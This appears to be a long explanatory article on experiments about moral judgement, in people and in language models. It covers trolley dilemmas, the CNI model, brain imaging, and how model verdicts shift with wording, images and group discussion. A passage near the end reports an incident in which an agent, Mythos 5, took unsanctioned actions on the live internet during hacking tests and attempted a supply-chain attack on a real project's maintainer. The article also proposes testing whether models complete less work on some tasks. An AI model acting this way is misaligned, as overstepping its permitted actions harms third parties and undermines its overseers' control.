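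Cushman and colleagues also showed participants pairs of scenarios they had rated differently and asked them to explain why. Participants named a difference that could account for their ratings in 81% of explanations for pairs contrasting acting with letting happen, 60% for pairs that varied contact, and only 32% for pairs contrasting harm as a means with harm as a side effect. Some participants rejected the factor that had apparently influenced their ratings; one guessed they had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Asking people for their reasons is therefore a less reliable way to find what drives their judgements than comparing their ratings of matched pairs.

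The contact pairs were also confounded, because Frank both touches his victim and uses his muscles to move him, while Evan does neither.

### Pushing by hand, with a pole and by accident

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) used four versions of the footbridge dilemma to separate the effects of touch and muscular force. A bystander pushes the victim with his hands, pushes him with a pole, or opens a trapdoor with a switch that is either beside the victim or some distance away. The researchers recruited participants in public places in New York and Boston. Each participant read one version and rated how morally acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale.

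Pushing with a pole was less acceptable than using the nearby switch (*d* = 0.40). Ratings did not differ significantly between pushing by hand and pushing with a pole, or between using the near and far switches. An online experiment with 91 people gave a similar result for a story in which someone must lighten a speedboat to save five swimmers. On the seven-point scale, the mean rating was 2.28 for pushing a passenger overboard by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he fell off.

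Much of the apparent effect of contact is therefore probably an effect of force. Contact may still have a modest effect of its own that these small samples could have missed, since only 72 people read the pole version and the speedboat groups averaged about 30.

Readers may also doubt that a falling man would stop a trolley, even when the story says he would. Greene and colleagues asked participants afterwards how likely the plan was to work in real life, and adjusted the ratings to account for their answers. People who expected a worse outcome than the story described rated the act lower, although they might have formed that expectation to justify a verdict they had already reached.

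In all four footbridge versions the victim is a means. To see whether force also matters when the harm is a side effect, Greene and colleagues gave 366 people one of four other stories:

- **Means, no force.** Joe turns the trolley onto a loop, where a man's body stops it.
- **Side effect, no force.** Joe turns it onto the same loop, where a heavy weight behind the man stops it.
- **Means, force.** Joe must push a man off a narrow footbridge to get to the switch in time.
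- **Side effect, force.** Joe runs along the footbridge to the switch and knocks the man off on the way.

Participants rated the deliberate push lower than each of the other three acts, which did not differ significantly from one another. The interaction was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006) but small, accounting for 2% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects in the analysis (partial η² = 0.02).

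These four stories are not perfectly matched. In the loop stories, intention depends on what stops the trolley. In the footbridge stories, it depends on whether Joe pushes the man or runs into him, and Joe needs the man out of the way but has no use for his body. The interaction could come partly from using two different kinds of "means". Greene and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far an agent's intention extends in such cases.

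They repeated the analysis on 19 of the scenarios from the 2006 experiment, regrouping them by force and intention. Here each scenario's average rating counted as one observation.

| Mean rating (1 to 7) | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm is a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Force lowered the rating by 0.66 points when the harm was a means. When the harm was a side effect, the rating was 0.28 points higher with force, but the difference was not significant. Averaged over both kinds of harm, force seems to lower the rating by only 0.19 points, which was not significant either. A researcher who looked only at main effects would have dismissed force, even though it matters a good deal in cases like the footbridge, where the harm is a means.

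The two analyses give different results for intention. Without force, intention made no significant difference in the loop stories, but it lowered the ratings by 0.67 points in the regrouped scenarios. The loop comparison is the weaker evidence, because with groups of 152 and 74 readers it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.2) at the usual significance threshold. The data therefore give more support to the claim that force matters chiefly when the harm is a means than to the reverse claim that intention matters only when there is force.

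People in earlier experiments judged the two loop stories differently, which Greene and colleagues attribute to wording. The earlier text called the man a "heavy object" in the story where his body stopped the trolley, but described him as standing in front of a heavy object in the story where the weight stopped it. People may have disliked hearing a man called an object.

A replication in 45 countries, *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), found the effect of personal force in all three groups of countries (Western, Eastern and Southern). The interaction between personal force and intention replicated in the Western group, but in the other two the evidence for or against it was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded. People's individualism or collectivism was not strongly associated with their judgements.

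Joe is never in danger, and his victim would otherwise live. Christensen and colleagues varied both factors, along with force and intention, in dilemmas they had revised to remove unintended differences. Participants were more willing to cause the harm when it was impersonal or a side effect, when their own life was at stake, and when the victim would have died anyway. The last two factors are common confounds in older dilemmas, where the person deciding is often at risk too, for example in a lifeboat or among refugees in hiding.

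### Kagan's objection to contrast cases

Philosophers had been arguing about single pairs of cases long before these experiments. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already drowning and watches him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Shelly Kagan objected to this kind of argument in *The additive fallacy* (1988). Rachels must assume that a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. That would follow if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each factor. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts, Kagan asked why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply. He also pointed out that one could describe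 another pair in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. The same reasoning would then prove both that killing is worse in itself and that it is not.

A view associated with Kant shows how factors can fail to add up. It holds that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Comparing a happy person with an unhappy one would then suggest that happiness is good if both were virtuous, and bad if both were vicious. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, uses this example and agrees that contrast arguments fail, but blames only a naive form of addition that counts overlapping parts twice. If overlaps are handled correctly, values can add up even on Kant's view. In the invented table above, for instance, −4 for force, −10 for intention and −26 for their combination add up to the full 40-point drop.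 An argument from a single pair still fails, because the −26 cannot be worked out from one pair.

Kagan was writing about what makes acts right or wrong, which no survey can settle. The corresponding claim about people's judgements is easier to test, and the 2009 experiments count against it. Someone who compared knocking a man off a footbridge by accident with diverting a trolley that kills him as a side effect would find no effect of personal force and might declare it irrelevant, but comparing the pole and switch cases would show an effect. This pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of the rating scale. Stretching or squeezing a scale can turn multiplication into addition, but it cannot make a zero difference in one row equal to a real difference in the other.

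Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, argues instead that if one pair of cases suggests that killing is worse than letting die and another suggests that it isn't, at least one intuition must be mistaken, and philosophers should look for an explanation of the error. This is reasonable if both intuitions concern killing in general, but if they concern only the cases described, both could be correct, because the difference between killing and letting die could interact with other features of the cases.

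A better defence of contrast cases doesn't require factors to add up. If two texts differ in only one factor and people judge them differently, that factor affects the judgement in that story. A researcher needs to assume additivity only when applying the result to other stories or treating a lack of difference as proof that the factor never matters. Pairs are also easier to match closely, because crossing two factors may force the writer to change the plot, as happened with the loop and the footbridge. Repeating a pair in several stories, as Cushman and colleagues did, keeps the close matching and gives some idea of how much the effect varies.

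### The CNI model

Even if a factor affects people's verdicts in every story, the verdicts alone don't show how it changes their thinking. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* lists three possible explanations for why people object more to personal harm, all of which would lead to the same verdict: it could make people more reluctant to cause harm, make them give less weight to the lives saved, or do both.

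Standard dilemmas can't separate these explanations, because the act that saves more lives also breaks a moral rule, and obeying the rule requires doing nothing. People high in psychopathy, for example, tend to approve of the sacrifice, but they may just care less about harming the victim. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews studies that used the CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017 to measure three tendencies separately: sensitivity to *consequences*, sensitivity to *norms*, and a general preference for *inaction*.

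The model needs four versions of each dilemma. In one set, a hospital director is dealing with a student who has a contagious virus and a weak immune system. In two versions, the choice is whether to give her a drug that will stop the virus from spreading but will kill her. A norm against killing forbids this. In the other two, the choice is whether to take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment she needs to survive, although this may spread the virus. A norm of saving life requires sending her home. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether acting does more good than harm.

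The model describes the answers as a tree of chances:

1. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, it follows the norm.
3. Otherwise, the answer is not to act with probability I, and to act with probability 1 − I.

Adding the branches that end in acting gives an equation for each version. The last column uses the estimates C = 0.12, N = 0.25 and I = 0.45, which *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* reports for all its participants together.

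| The norm… | Acting does… | Probability of acting | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbids acting | more good than harm | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 48% |
| forbids acting | more harm than good | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 36% |
| requires acting | more good than harm | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 70% |
| requires acting | more harm than good | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 58% |

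We can calculate the estimates from the percentages. C is the difference between the first two rows, 48 − 36 = 12 points. Among the remaining 88%, the norm accounts for 58 − 36 = 22 points, so N = 22 / 88 = 0.25. The version does not affect the other 66%, of which 36 points are for acting and 30 are for not acting, so I = 30 / 66 ≈ 0.45.

In that study, people with internet addiction had a lower N than the comparison group (0.20 versus 0.36), but C did not differ significantly. A trolley problem would have made the people with internet addiction look more concerned with saving lives.

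The model also helps with the problem of question wording. Gawronski and Ng pooled the studies that compared the two kinds of question and found that people were less sensitive to norms (*r* = −0.15) and more inclined not to act (*r* = 0.22) when asked what they would do than when asked what was acceptable. In a trolley problem, these differences have opposite effects on people's answers and can cancel out.

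The equations require consequences to have the same effect under both kinds of norm (48 − 36 and 70 − 58 are both 12), so they rule out an interaction between norms and consequences. This is an important limitation. Because there are four percentages and only three unknowns, the model can be tested in one way, by checking whether this restriction holds. Gawronski and Ng report adequate fit in all but a few of the studies they reviewed, which is reassuring, though a small study could easily miss an interaction.

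The order of the steps is open to challenge too. *CAN Algorithm* proposes a tree in which people weigh norms and consequences at the same time and follow whichever is stronger. Algebra shows that its equations can produce exactly the same sets of four percentages as the original tree's, so no amount of data from the four versions could show whether people consider consequences first. This is a problem for anyone who reads the original tree as a theory of how people decide, but not for Gawronski and Ng, who treat C, N and I as descriptions of patterns in the answers rather than as mental steps.

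The preference for inaction is also hard to measure reliably. When the same people took the test twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I.

The four versions are less closely matched than they look. Changing the norm in the hospital dilemma means replacing a lethal drug with a journey home, so N also reflects anything else that people like or dislike about those two acts. The consequences are better controlled, because "deadly" goes with the better outcome in one pair and the worse outcome in the other. A general tendency to act whenever a virus is deadly would therefore produce a poor fit rather than a higher C.

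### Intention in the brain

Crossing the factors also improves brain-imaging experiments. In *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments*, Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues (2006) scanned 24 people as they judged 36 scenarios. The scenarios varied in whether acting would reduce the total harm, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether the language was plain or colourful. Twelve scenarios applied the same combinations to possessions, such as burning two acres of one's own wildflowers to save five acres from a brush fire. Greene's original set of scenarios had no such counterparts.

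In stories where killing some people would save a larger number, wording affected the verdicts more than intention did.

| | Plain language | Colourful language |
|---|---|---|
| Means: "wrong" | 63% | 88% |
| Means: "would do it" | 40% | 13% |
| Side effect: "wrong" | 67% | 79% |
| Side effect: "would do it" | 46% | 25% |

Colourful language raised the share of "wrong" answers by 18.5 points on average, and making the harm a means to an end raised it by 2.5. Each cell had only two stories, so a peculiarity of one story could shift these numbers considerably. Still, if personal dilemmas are written more vividly than the impersonal ones they are compared with, style alone could produce a sizeable gap in verdicts.

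The same results correct Kahane and Shackel's report of a gap between answers to "Is it wrong?" and "Would you?" for footbridge-type acts. The published table shows that their figures for the two questions, 69% and 8%, are for acts that kill as many people as they save. Someone can think such an act permissible and still see no point in doing it. In plainly worded stories that resemble the footbridge case, 37% thought the act was not wrong and 40% said they would do it, so there was almost no gap.

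In the scans, intended harm to people went with more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal pole, which the researchers associate with emotion, and less in areas they associate with reasoning. They expected a similar pattern for doing harm as opposed to allowing it, but when acting and not acting would lead to the same number of deaths, the areas linked with reasoning were more active and those linked with emotion were less active. Both results are tentative, because some of the clusters of activity may be chance findings. The researchers counted any cluster of ten or more neighbouring points that each passed the 5% threshold, and did not correct for the number of places they searched.

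Averages over a brain region can also miss information in its fine pattern of activity. Researchers look for this information by training a program, called a classifier, to tell two kinds of trial apart using some of the scans, then testing it on the rest. This is called *decoding*, and a probe applies the same idea to a language model's hidden states. In 2013 Koster-Hale and colleagues used patterns of brain activity to tell whether people were reading about intentional or accidental harm.

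A classifier will use any consistent difference between the two kinds of trial, including differences in wording or difficulty, and what it learns may not carry over to new material. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* describes a related experiment on people's own intentions to act. A classifier could decode what people intended when it was trained and tested in the same context, and also when their reasons differed, but not when it was trained in one context and tested in another.

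People take intent into account. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms*, 49 participants judged stories that varied the agent's intent and the outcome independently. Intent had a very large effect on condemnation (partial η² = 0.82), and outcome had a slightly smaller one (0.72). The two also interacted (0.39), in that a bad outcome added more blame when the agent meant no harm than when the agent intended harm.

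But the verdict need not depend on the activity the classifier decodes, because readers have to work out what the agent knew just to follow the story. To test whether it does, researchers could disrupt the decoded region while people judge both intentional and accidental harms. If the verdict depends on information about intent in that region, people should judge the two kinds of harm more alike. If they judged both more harshly or both more mildly, the region might have a different role.

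## Which factors change the answers of language models

A language model can take part in the same kind of experiment as the people in the studies above. Unlike a person, it starts each run afresh, so it can judge both versions of a dilemma many times without remembering its earlier answers. Researchers can therefore estimate a factor's effect from the answers alone, even when they cannot access the model's internal activity.

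### From answers to an effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is more willing to break a rule for a relative than for a stranger. She writes a dilemma about a stranger, makes a second version that changes "a stranger" to "your brother", and asks the model about each version 60 times. If the model chooses to break the rule in 12 answers about the stranger and 21 about the brother, the estimated probabilities of breaking it are 0.20 and 0.35, and the shift is 0.15.

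One dilemma is little evidence about the effect of family ties in general, so she edits four more in the same way. The five shifts are 0.15, 0.05, 0, 0.25 and −0.05, with an average of 0.08. To see how much this average depends on the dilemmas she happened to write, she draws five shifts at random from her five, allowing repeats, and averages them. She repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages, called a *bootstrap* confidence interval. It runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.18, so five dilemmas are too few to rule out an average effect of zero.

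With 60 answers per version, the randomness in a model's replies gives the shift for a single dilemma a standard error of at most 0.09. In the average over 269 dilemmas, this error falls below 0.006. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between dilemmas, which adding dilemmas would reduce but asking the same questions again would not.

Results are much harder to interpret when a model answers each version only once. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put 27 trolley problems to 14 models under ten ethical framings, such as utilitarianism and family loyalty. They collected 3,780 answers, one for each combination, and left the settings that control randomness at their defaults. If a model pulled the lever 70% of the time whatever the framing, its single answers under two framings would still differ in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Averages over all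 27 problems are more reliable than any one of these differences.

### Benefits, suffering and family ties

The largest set of dilemmas built for this purpose is Contextual MoralChoice, from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. The researchers started from an existing collection of two-action dilemmas and kept those where annotators agreed that exactly one action breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The final set has 302 base dilemmas, 108 of which have all three variations.

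| Version | What the hostage dilemma describes | Dilemmas | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A gang holds a group of hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them | 302 | 36 |
| Consequentialist | The killing could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 | 46 |
| Emotional | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas for help | 138 | 49 |
| Relational | The hostages are "your family" | 178 | 38 |

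The choice is the same in every version: kill the leader or refuse to. The researchers asked about each version in three ways, with the options in both orders, ten times each. For dilemma *i*, the shift is

shift_i = p(break the rule | varied version) − p(break the rule | base version)

and the effect of a variation is the average shift over all dilemmas that have it.

The 22 instruction-tuned models tested were all from 2025 or earlier and ranged from small open models to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the base dilemmas, the median probability of breaking the rule was below one half for 19 of the 22. All three variations raised this probability for nearly every model, in most cases by 5 to 15 percentage points. Averaged over models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect, followed by suffering and then family ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, responding less to benefits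 than to the other two.

The effects also depend on which rule would be broken. Making the beneficiary a friend or relative raised rule-breaking by 15.7 points when the rule was "Do not deprive of pleasure", but by only 2.7 when it was "Do not deceive". As with the boxcar and pond stories, the average effect may be a poor guide to any particular case. No dilemma combined two variations, so the data cannot show whether, for example, screams matter more when they come from a relative.

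Some of the edits change more than the factor they are named for. In the hostage dilemma, the consequentialist version adds a mention of further crimes by the gang, so a model that breaks the rule more often might be responding to a larger benefit rather than to a plainer statement of the same one. The consequentialist and emotional versions also add about ten words or more, all in favour of the same side. Controls with irrelevant additions of equal length would show how much of the shift comes from extra text, but the researchers acknowledge that they had none. The relational version isolates its factor best of the three because it usually replaces only a few words.

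The study also concludes that the shift is about the same size however strictly a model follows rules in the base dilemmas. The researchers plotted each model's average probability of breaking the rule in the varied dilemmas against its average in the base dilemmas and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean a constant shift. For the emotional variation the line is

p(varied) = 0.12 + 0.87 × p(base)

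which predicts a shift of about 9 points for a model that breaks the rule 25% of the time, and 5 or 6 points for one that breaks it half the time. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.72 to 1.02. A constant shift is therefore possible, but so is one that shrinks noticeably. The data give firmer support to a more modest claim, that strictness in the base dilemmas did not protect any model from being moved.

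### Whether models and people respond alike

The researchers gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 volunteers, most of them Europeans under 35, and asked them to answer by intuition. Each volunteer saw one version of each dilemma. The table compares the shifts in their answers with those of two models, each run with and without a reasoning mode.

| Shift towards breaking the rule, in points | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
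|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 11.6 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| People (95% interval) | 8.3 (4 to 13) | 10.5 (4 to 18) | 12.2 (5 to 19) |

People seem to respond most to family ties and least to stated benefits, the reverse of the average model. But the intervals for people overlap so much that the order of the factors could easily change in a larger survey. The averages for the models also come from many more dilemmas than the 20 that people saw.

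A model could have the same average shift as the volunteers but shift in different dilemmas. To check this, the researchers calculated two scores for each model on the 20 shared dilemmas. *Base agreement* is the share of base dilemmas in which the model and the volunteers fall into the same class: mostly for breaking the rule (above 60%), mostly against (below 40%), or undecided. *Sensitivity alignment* is the rank correlation between the model's shifts and the volunteers' shifts. It is high if a variation shifts the model's answers most in the dilemmas where it shifts the volunteers' answers most.

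| Model | Base agreement | Alignment: consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small and fairly old model, often disagreed with the volunteers about the base dilemmas, but when the dilemmas were varied, its answers shifted more like theirs than almost any other model's did. GPT-4.1 agreed with the volunteers more on the base dilemmas, but its shifts matched theirs much less closely on two of the three variations. The study concludes that a model that agrees with people on the base dilemmas does not necessarily respond to changes in them as people do.

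In the published scores, the average of a model's three alignment scores correlates with its base agreement at about 0.6 across the 22 models. Agreement on the base dilemmas is therefore a rough guide to whether a model's shifts resemble people's, but it is unreliable for any single model.

The alignment scores are also very noisy. About 33 volunteers saw each version of a dilemma, so chance alone would give the human shift in one dilemma a standard deviation of up to 12 points. The measured shifts had standard deviations of 11 to 16 points across dilemmas, so much of the difference between dilemmas may be due to chance. In that case, even a model with exactly the same sensitivities as people would get a modest score. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 66 scores do. The highest score, from OpenHermes, may be partly due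 to chance.

The researchers also altered the sensitivity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states during a run. For the vector, they used a weighted average of the difference between its hidden states on the varied and the base prompts. On 32 dilemmas they had set aside, each unit of steering strength changed the shift by 1.7 to 2.6 points. Subtracting enough of the vector removed or reversed the shift, but lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 points.

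Adding the vector also made the model break more rules in the base dilemmas, which mention no screams or family, by 2.0 to 2.8 points per unit. The vector might represent the factor, so that the model behaves as if the screams were there. It might equally make the model more likely to break rules in general, especially since the researchers gave the most weight to dilemmas in which the model had moved towards breaking rules.

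### Acting, refraining and saying "no"

In the hostage dilemma, breaking the rule requires acting, so a model that favours inaction will seem to base its answer on the rule. A model that tends to answer "no" will also seem to do so if the question is whether to kill the leader.

In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", a bias that people did not share, so their advice could change when a question was reworded to be about refraining instead of acting.

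Asking both questions about the same dilemma separates the two tendencies. In this invented example, a model gives advice on whether a woman should act:

| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Advice to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should she act? | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Should she refrain? | 40% | 60% | 60% |

On average across the two questions, 40% of the model's answers favor acting and 70% are "no", which are 10 points below and 20 points above an even split. The tendency to answer "no" is therefore stronger than the tendency to advise against acting. A researcher who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model opposes acting 80% of the time.

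Like other habits of answering, these tendencies cancel out of a matched pair if they affect both versions equally. But if the model says "no" almost every time, there is little room for any factor to make a difference. The tendency may also change when researchers present the dilemma in another format.

### Intention, self-interest and pictures

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on changes of format. It tests six models that accept pictures as well as text: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash, Llama-3.2-90B, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, and two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

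Each of the study's 23 dilemmas has eight versions, one for each combination of three factors: whether the agent uses personal force, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent gains from acting. For example, in one version where the agent gains, someone who ignores a theft that keeps a starving stranger alive also receives a bonus. The models had to answer only "yes" or "no", and "yes" meant acting.

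Each dilemma came in three formats:

- **Text.** The model read a short description.
- **Image.** The model saw a scene in the style of a video game, with the description printed in the picture.
- **Caption.** The model first described the picture and copied out its text, then judged the dilemma from what it had written.

Because the caption contains much of the same information as the picture, Yang and colleagues attribute differences between the caption and image formats to visual processing.

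Each factor's effect was estimated with logistic regression, which measures effects on the logarithm of the odds that the model acts. A coefficient of −0.42 multiplies the odds by e^−0.42, or about 0.66. A model that would otherwise act half the time would then act about 40% of the time.

| Factor and model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means, Llama-3.2-90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
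| Harm is a means, GPT-4o-mini | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| Agent gains, LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

When Llama read the dilemmas as text, it was less willing to cause harm as a means, as people generally are. This reluctance disappeared with pictures. LLaVA avoided acting for its own gain with text but favoured it with images. Yang and colleagues also varied personal force but give no separate estimate of its effect, so the study does not show whether these models share people's aversion to it.

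The study had no human participants, but Christensen and colleagues found that people were more willing to cause harm when their own lives were at stake. Most of the models were less willing to act for their own gain when they read the dilemma as text. The two results are not directly comparable, because the gain here was a bonus, which is a much weaker excuse than survival.

Two of the trolley problems in Ding and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison because they differ only in who dies on the other track. On the website that published the problems, 73% of votes were for pulling the lever when it would kill one other person, but only 38% when it would kill the voter. Every model in Ding and colleagues' table of choices pulled the lever in both cases. The models had no lives to lose by choosing to sacrifice themselves, but the voters were not risking theirs either.

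Pictures also changed how much the number of lives at stake affected the models' answers. In a separate set of nine dilemmas, Yang and colleagues varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. With text, Llama's probability of acting rose from about 10% at the worst ratio to 60% at the best. With pictures, it stayed between 30% and 35%. LLaVA acted about 10% of the time with text and almost always with pictures, even when ten times as many lives would be lost as saved.

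Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something in the models like people's fast, intuitive thinking. A simpler explanation, that the models don't use the numbers when they answer, fits much of the data equally well. It would produce a flat line like Llama's. The researchers did check that the models could copy out the printed text, and on these sets of dilemmas the copies were at least 95% similar to the original. But a model that can copy a text may still make little use of it when giving a verdict.

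LLaVA's results could reflect a tendency to say "yes" to questions about pictures, since Yang and colleagues did not also ask whether to refrain. That would make its coefficient of +0.46 for personal gain hard to interpret. A coefficient of that size raises a probability of 50% to 61%, but one of 97% only to 98%, so personal gain would hardly change LLaVA's answers if it says "yes" to nearly everything.

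Gemini-2.5-flash remained about as sensitive to the numbers with pictures as with text, and the larger Qwen model was more consistent across formats than the smaller one. The drop in sensitivity in other models therefore seems to depend on the model rather than on pictures as such.

The eight versions of a dilemma are not always close matches, because changing a factor sometimes meant changing the plot. For example, one version of the "footbridge" dilemma replaces the footbridge with a driver whose brakes have failed, who can swerve to avoid six people but would kill three others. Averaging over 23 dilemmas reduces the influence of details specific to one story, but it would not remove a plot difference that regularly accompanies a factor.

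### Groups of models

Whether a model judges a dilemma alone or in a group can also affect its verdict. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in pairs or threes. After six rounds, each copy privately rated the act from 1 to 7 for moral acceptability. For comparison, a single copy reflected on the dilemma and rated the act alone. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ.

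Groups of model copies were more accepting of harm in personal dilemmas than lone copies were. The pooled effect was 0.59 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.05. If a lone copy gave a rating of 5 or higher half the time, copies in a group would do so about 64% of the time. Groups and lone copies did not differ significantly on impersonal dilemmas. All six models became more accepting in groups, although for GPT-4.1 the change was significant only in groups of three.

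Groups of people also become more willing to accept harm for the greater good. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study that used the CNI model and attributed this entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. To see whether the same was true of language models, they compared ratings for the CNI model's four kinds of dilemma. Ratings pooled over all six language models rose significantly for only one kind, in which acting does more good than harm and also respects the norm. They interpreted this as the same pattern as in people.

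That reading doesn't explain why Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant increase in approval when acting does more good than harm but *breaks* a norm. Greater sensitivity to consequences, on its own, should increase approval in those cases too. A rise in sensitivity to norms could cancel that increase, but they conclude that sensitivity to norms stayed the same.

The other evidence on what caused the shift is inconsistent. According to the paper's text, groups showed more *impartial beneficence* (equal concern for everyone) on a separate questionnaire. But in the paper's table, the estimates for five of the six models are negative, which would mean groups were less impartial. There is much stronger evidence that ratings for personal dilemmas increased than for any explanation of the increase.

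It is also unclear whether being in a group causes the difference, because copies in a group wrote and read six rounds of argument before the final rating, while the lone copy reflected only once. A lone copy that reconsidered its own answer for six rounds would be a closer match.

### From verdicts to conduct

A factor may change a model's stated judgement of an act without changing the model's behaviour, or the reverse. Models have chosen harm more often through a tool call than when picking between stated options. Researchers can also use matched prompts to study behaviour, by giving two versions of a task to an *agent*, a model that carries out work by running commands and using other software.

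Such a comparison could help to answer a question raised by an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

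In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The model opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to cooperate. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. It was unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

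In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. One possible reason is that the model did not realise real people were involved. Researchers could test this with a matched pair of prompts, running the scenario many times with and without a sentence saying the target is a real, unrelated person, and comparing how often the model attacks.

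If the sentence made no difference, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might have believed the sentence and attacked anyway, or treated it as part of the exercise. Changing a sentence in the prompt changes the factor only if the model believes the sentence, so researchers would also need to check what the model believed, as Greene and colleagues did with their participants.

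A model's conduct can also differ in how much work it completes. Researchers could give a model the same coding task under two descriptions, once as safety research and once as research into making models more capable, and count the items it finishes each time. This avoids cue words that might prompt a moral answer, but it would not show whether the model judges the two kinds of work differently when asked.

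## When wording, question form or refusal changes the answer

A model can give different verdicts on two prompts that don't differ in any morally relevant way. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, researchers asked it essentially the same question in several wordings, including "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that the model argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. Either the wording or the randomness in the model's replies could explain this, and telling which requires running each wording many times.

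### One prompt, a thousand times

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ran a single wording a thousand times per model to test whether models that reason before answering are more utilitarian, as Greene's dual-process theory would suggest for people. They compared GPT-4o, which answers straight away, with o1-mini, which OpenAI designed to reason first. The prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer only yes or no and to give the number of deaths. The footbridge prompt had the same form.

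GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever in 41.5% of its replies, and o1-mini did so in 99.2%. For pushing the person off the footbridge, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues called the difference a utilitarian turn but acknowledged that they had not tried other prompts.

This comparison keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. GPT-4o and o1-mini differ in more than reasoning, and they may also respond differently to that particular prompt. Johannes Himmelreich tested this in March 2026 for *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, along with two models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

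With the original prompt and 1,000 requests per model and dilemma, the pattern on the lever reappeared. GPT-4o said yes 30% of the time, o3 87% and o3-mini 100%. But GPT-4o-mini said yes 99% of the time without any reasoning. Himmelreich then tried other wordings, with 100 requests each. This is how GPT-4o answered:

| Lever prompt | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 17% | 48% | 21% |
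| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 14% | 47% | 25% |
| "Should you…?" instead of "Should I…?" | 38% | 59% | 3% | 0% |
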